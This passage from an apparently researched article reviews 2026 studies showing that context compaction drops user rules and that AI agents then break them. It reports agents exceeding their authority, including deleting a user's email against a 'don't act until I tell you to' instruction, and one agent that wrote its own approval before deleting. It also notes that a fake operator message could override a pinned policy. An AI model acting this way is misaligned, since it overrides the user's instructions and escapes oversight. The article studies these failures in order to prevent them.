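Compared with the control runs, which had no policy, a visible policy reduced violations by 47 percentage points and a compacted one by 17, so compaction removed nearly two thirds of the policy's effect. Five of the seven models still did better with a compacted policy than with none. Chen suggests that compacting a policy can be worse than never stating it, citing DeepSeek, whose violation rate was 37% with no policy and 59% with a compacted one, but that difference is only six sessions, or less than two standard errors.

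To check whether the missing policy caused the failures, Chen edited the summaries given to GLM-5.1. The model broke the policy 60% of the time when the summary omitted it and 0% of the time when Chen put it back. The model also never broke the policy when it was visible in an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens, so length alone didn't cause the violations. That history is far shorter, though, than the conversations in which other researchers found decay.

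*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in simulated workplace tasks, such as restoring an earlier version of a company's software. Five models exceeded their authority in 0% of runs when the compacted history kept the limits, and in 87% when the researchers deliberately left them out. The 87% comes from the four tasks with the highest violation rates; across all ten tasks in that part of the study, the figure was 62%.

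Losing a rule also leads to violations only when the agent can take the forbidden action. In an earlier set of runs, Ying and colleagues found no violations when the action was unavailable, even without the limits in the context. When it was available, agents exceeded their authority in 55% of runs without the limits and 9% of runs with them.

How often a rule goes missing depends on which model writes the summary. Chen had three models continue from each other's summaries, with 15 sessions for each pairing. The agents broke the policy in 7% to 13% of sessions after a summary by GLM, and in 33% to 93% after one by DeepSeek. Chen concludes that the summariser, not the agent, drives the failure, but the agent matters too. Given DeepSeek's summaries, Claude broke the policy in 33% of sessions and DeepSeek in 93%.

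Shorter summaries omitted rules more often. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the policy fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. The main test also used a tight word limit, so its 30% violation rate doesn't estimate how often ordinary agents break rules after compaction. In another test, repeated compaction increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds.

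Dropping the oldest messages, as the SEQUOR experiments did when a conversation outgrew the window, led to violations in 38% of sessions, compared with 26% for summaries in the same comparison. A method that always kept the oldest turn had no violations because that turn contained the policy, but it wouldn't protect a rule that the user added later.

Violations also increased much more for company policies than for ordinary safety norms. They rose by 50 points for five company policies, such as a $100 spending limit or a ban on emails in languages other than English, but by only 6 points for four safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Models already refuse many unsafe requests without a rule, so losing a safety rule changes little. Nothing in a model's training would suggest that one company's spending limit is $100, so an agent has no reason to follow that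 limit once the rule is gone. The smaller increase for safety norms therefore doesn't mean that summaries kept them more often.

### The agent that deleted email

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, studied side constraints, their term for users' standing instructions about how to carry out a task. They began by imitating an incident that Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, reported in February 2026. She had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting her email.

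In the experiment, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b works through an inbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens. The user asks for suggestions on what to delete and adds "don't act until I tell you to". The delete tool requires no approval, so the instruction is the only restraint on the agent. Whenever the agent stops, it receives a scripted message to keep going, but no message authorises a deletion.

Compaction happened once, at 100,000 tokens, with OpenClaw's summary prompt. The researchers made 20 summaries and continued from each with five different phrases, such as "Continue." or "Keep working.", for 100 sessions. In a second version, the first message after compaction also restated the constraint.

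| | Sessions with a deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, constraint restated | 13 of 100 |

Each set of five sessions shares the same history before compaction, so the first row represents only 20 separate runs, each counted five times. Zero deletions in 20 runs is compatible with a true deletion rate of up to about 14%. The other two rows also depend on only 20 summaries.

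Five of the 20 summaries kept the constraint, and these were used in 25 sessions. Agents deleted email in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summary had dropped the constraint (37%). Most agents without the constraint still didn't delete anything, perhaps because the summary described the task as making suggestions.

In the 13 failures after a reminder, the constraint was in the newest user message, so a missing rule can't have caused them. One agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. Another asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool, and eventually deleted eight emails.

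The summary may have contributed by changing the task. In one of the paper's examples, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam email. The reminder then conflicted with the agent's apparent goal. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes a related problem, in which an agent can't tell a plan the summariser invented from an established fact. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examines the reverse of rule loss, in which agents' summaries contain policies nobody gave them.

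### Where the 17% survival figure comes from

Wang and colleagues then tested 15 constraints in a larger benchmark, ConPact. They added each constraint to the first user message of 50 chat, 50 tool-use and 50 research histories, most of them about 100,000 tokens long. GPT-5.4 judged whether the compacted version still contained the constraint, and its judgments matched a human's in all 50 cases they both checked.

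The paper reports that compaction kept only 17% of the constraints on average, and other researchers now cite this figure. It matches the plain average of the 24 results in the paper's full table, which covers eight methods in three settings. But those results range from 0% to 98%, and the average depends heavily on which methods it includes:

| Results included | Constraints kept |
|---|---|
| All eight methods | 17% |
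| Without GPT-5.4-mini | 6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini only, with two summary prompts | 50% |
| All methods that use a language model to write a summary | 23% |

Two of the eight methods don't write summaries. One keeps only the five most recent turns, so it almost always loses a constraint from the first message. The other deletes tokens that a small model scores as unimportant. GPT-5.4-mini was tested fewer times than the other models and on longer histories, of about 220,000 tokens. Counting every test equally, instead of every result, would lower the overall average from 17% to about 11%. The 17% is correct as an average for this set of methods, but it can't be used to predict what a particular product will keep.

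The choice of summary prompt had no consistent effect. OpenClaw's prompt has a section for constraints and preferences, and with it GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of constraints in the research setting but 7% in the chat setting. With Anthropic's more general prompt, it kept 26% in the research setting and 28% in the chat setting. The chat histories may be an unusually hard test, because the researchers made each one by joining about 128 separate conversations.

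Constraints that came later in the history survived more often, at least in the tool-use setting. With OpenClaw's prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of the constraints in the first user message, 57% of those in the middle and 80% of those in the last message before compaction. In SEQUOR, by contrast, models seemed to stop following late rules sooner than opening rules. A late rule may therefore be more likely to survive the next compaction, but models may stop following it sooner while it is still visible.

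The benchmark also helps separate deletion from decay. Wang and colleagues had a model choose between a compliant and a non-compliant answer to a question, and compared its choices with and without the constraint. For six of the constraints, they also ran a version of the tool-use test in which the model wrote its own reply or called a tool. The table shows how many points the constraint added to compliance, calculated from the published rates.

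| Setting | Constraint stated after a summary, just before the question | Constraint in the full history | Constraint stated before compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 52 | 19 | 8 |
| Research | 47 | 22 | 5 |
| Chat | 43 | 8 | 3 |
| Tool use, free replies | 72 | 46 | 4 |

In the multiple-choice tests, the constraint had much less effect in the full history than when it came just before the question, although it was still there. This looks like decay, and compaction then removed most of the remaining effect. With free replies, the constraint kept about 63% of its effect in the full history and 6% after compaction, so deletion accounts for most of the loss. The relative size of decay and deletion therefore depends on how the test measures compliance.

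The last column probably overstates what survives, because the baseline is the full history without the constraint, and compaction can change a model's answers for other reasons. In the tool-use setting, the method that deletes individual tokens kept none of the constraints, yet compliance was 4 points above the baseline. A better control would be a compacted history that never contained the constraint.

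Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software bug reports and feature requests. No method kept more than 28.6% of them. Keeping only the five latest turns preserved 17.5%, because the agent had sometimes restated a constraint in those turns while working. Users have little control over whether an agent does this.

### Rule loss in coding sessions

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tracked rules through many rounds of compaction. Their agents had to rebuild a program using only its documentation and a runnable copy. The first user message contained three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Each summary replaced the whole message history, so a rule stayed in the context only if the summary restated it.

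Of the three rules, an average of 0.92 were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth, even though the summariser was explicitly asked to include constraints that should persist. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the summaries, and a person who labelled 110 of them mostly agreed. When they disagreed, Claude was usually more lenient, so the true losses may be slightly higher.

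The models differed widely over all their summaries:

| Model | Summaries missing all three rules | Summaries missing at least one | Average rules missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 43% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 90% | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80% | 99% | 2.73 |

Salle and colleagues attribute the growing loss to summaries of summaries. Once one summary omits a rule, later summaries can't restore it. Inspect's method avoids part of this problem by summarising only what has happened since the previous summary.

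Part of the rise occurred because some models compacted more often than others. At the lowest trigger, GPT-5.3-Codex averaged about 28 compactions per run across the study's benchmarks, GPT-5.4 about 15 and Claude Opus 4.6 about 5, so the later averages come mostly from the models that drop the most rules. But if the three models had contributed equally to the first summary and dropped rules at their overall rates, that summary would have been missing an average of 1.67 rules, and the observed average was only 0.92. Unless Claude's runs greatly outnumbered the others, at least one model's summaries must have omitted more rules as a run went on.

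The researchers also studied 44 real coding sessions between people and agents. A language model extracted 269 user constraints that were still active before a compaction, and a judge checked whether the next summary kept them. The summaries kept 81% overall, but the losses were uneven:

| Type of constraint | Missing from the summary |
|---|---|
| Feature requests, about what to build | 6.2% |
| Working instructions, such as pausing for review between phases | 35.9% |
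| Exclusions, such as files the agent must not change | 36.8% |

Summaries dropped working instructions and exclusions about six times as often as feature requests. With a second judge, from another developer, the overall loss was 24.5% and the broad pattern was the same. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. An agent can also often recover a feature request by reading the code it has already written, but the code is unlikely to show that the user wanted to review each phase.

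The 81% kept here and the 17% in ConPact measure different things. The real sessions include many feature requests, which Wang and colleagues would mostly class as part of the task. About 64% of working instructions and exclusions survived, still far more than in ConPact. These sessions came from Claude Code, with different models and summary prompts, and the constraints belonged to the work in progress, whereas ConPact inserted most of its constraints into unrelated histories.

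It is less clear how often the missing rules led to violations. In the program-rebuilding task, agents broke 0.6% of the rules that a summary had dropped and 0.3% of those it had kept, counting each rule separately after each compaction. In the real sessions, among constraints that became relevant again, agents broke 29% of the dropped ones (7 of 24) and 19% of the kept ones (26 of 137). Both differences could easily be due to chance. Of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule in the two main rebuilding tasks, 10 did so before any compaction.

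These weak links are consistent with the large effects in Chen's test. Chen ended every session with a request that invited the agent to break the missing rule, whereas half of the dropped constraints in the real sessions never came up again. A user may therefore lose several rules without noticing until one of them matters.

### Keeping rules outside the summary

The simplest remedy is to ask the summariser to preserve rules. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends a custom summary prompt when the default summary drops something needed later. Wang and colleagues added a request to preserve rules to Anthropic's prompt and tested it in the chat setting. Most constraints still disappeared, but the share kept rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3-30B.

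Pinning is more reliable because the rule is never summarised. The harness stores it separately and inserts it word for word after each compaction. In Chen's main test, pinning reduced violations from 30% to 0% and added only about 47 tokens. It didn't make agents too cautious either, as they completed 99% of permitted actions with the rule pinned, compared with 90% when it was in the full history.

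Wang and colleagues automated the choice of what to pin with a small model that reads each user message and adds any standing rule to a list, which the harness places after the summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the constraints, and compliance rose to between 93% and 96%. The small model records a rule only if it would clearly still apply to an unrelated request several turns later. This avoids storing one-off requests, but it could miss a rule that the user states loosely. Chen's method also requires a rule that the harness can quote, so it doesn't cover expectations that the user never states.

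A pinned list can also become outdated. The procedure Wang and colleagues describe adds new rules and skips duplicates, but it has no step for removing a rule that the user cancels. A cancelled rule can then stay in effect, as it did in Zhu and Yuan's test. The harness therefore needs to track changes to the rules and check who is allowed to make them. Chen found that a message falsely claiming to be an operator's update could sometimes override a pinned policy, because the model cannot reliably verify who wrote the message.

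The model may fail to follow a rule even when the rule is current and correctly pinned. Anthropic notes that Claude treats CLAUDE.md files as context, not enforced configuration, and recommends using a hook, which is code that runs before a tool call, to block an action regardless of what the model decides. In the inbox experiment, a hook that blocked the delete tool until the user approved would have stopped the deletions in all 30 sessions where they occurred, including the two whose summaries had kept the instruction.
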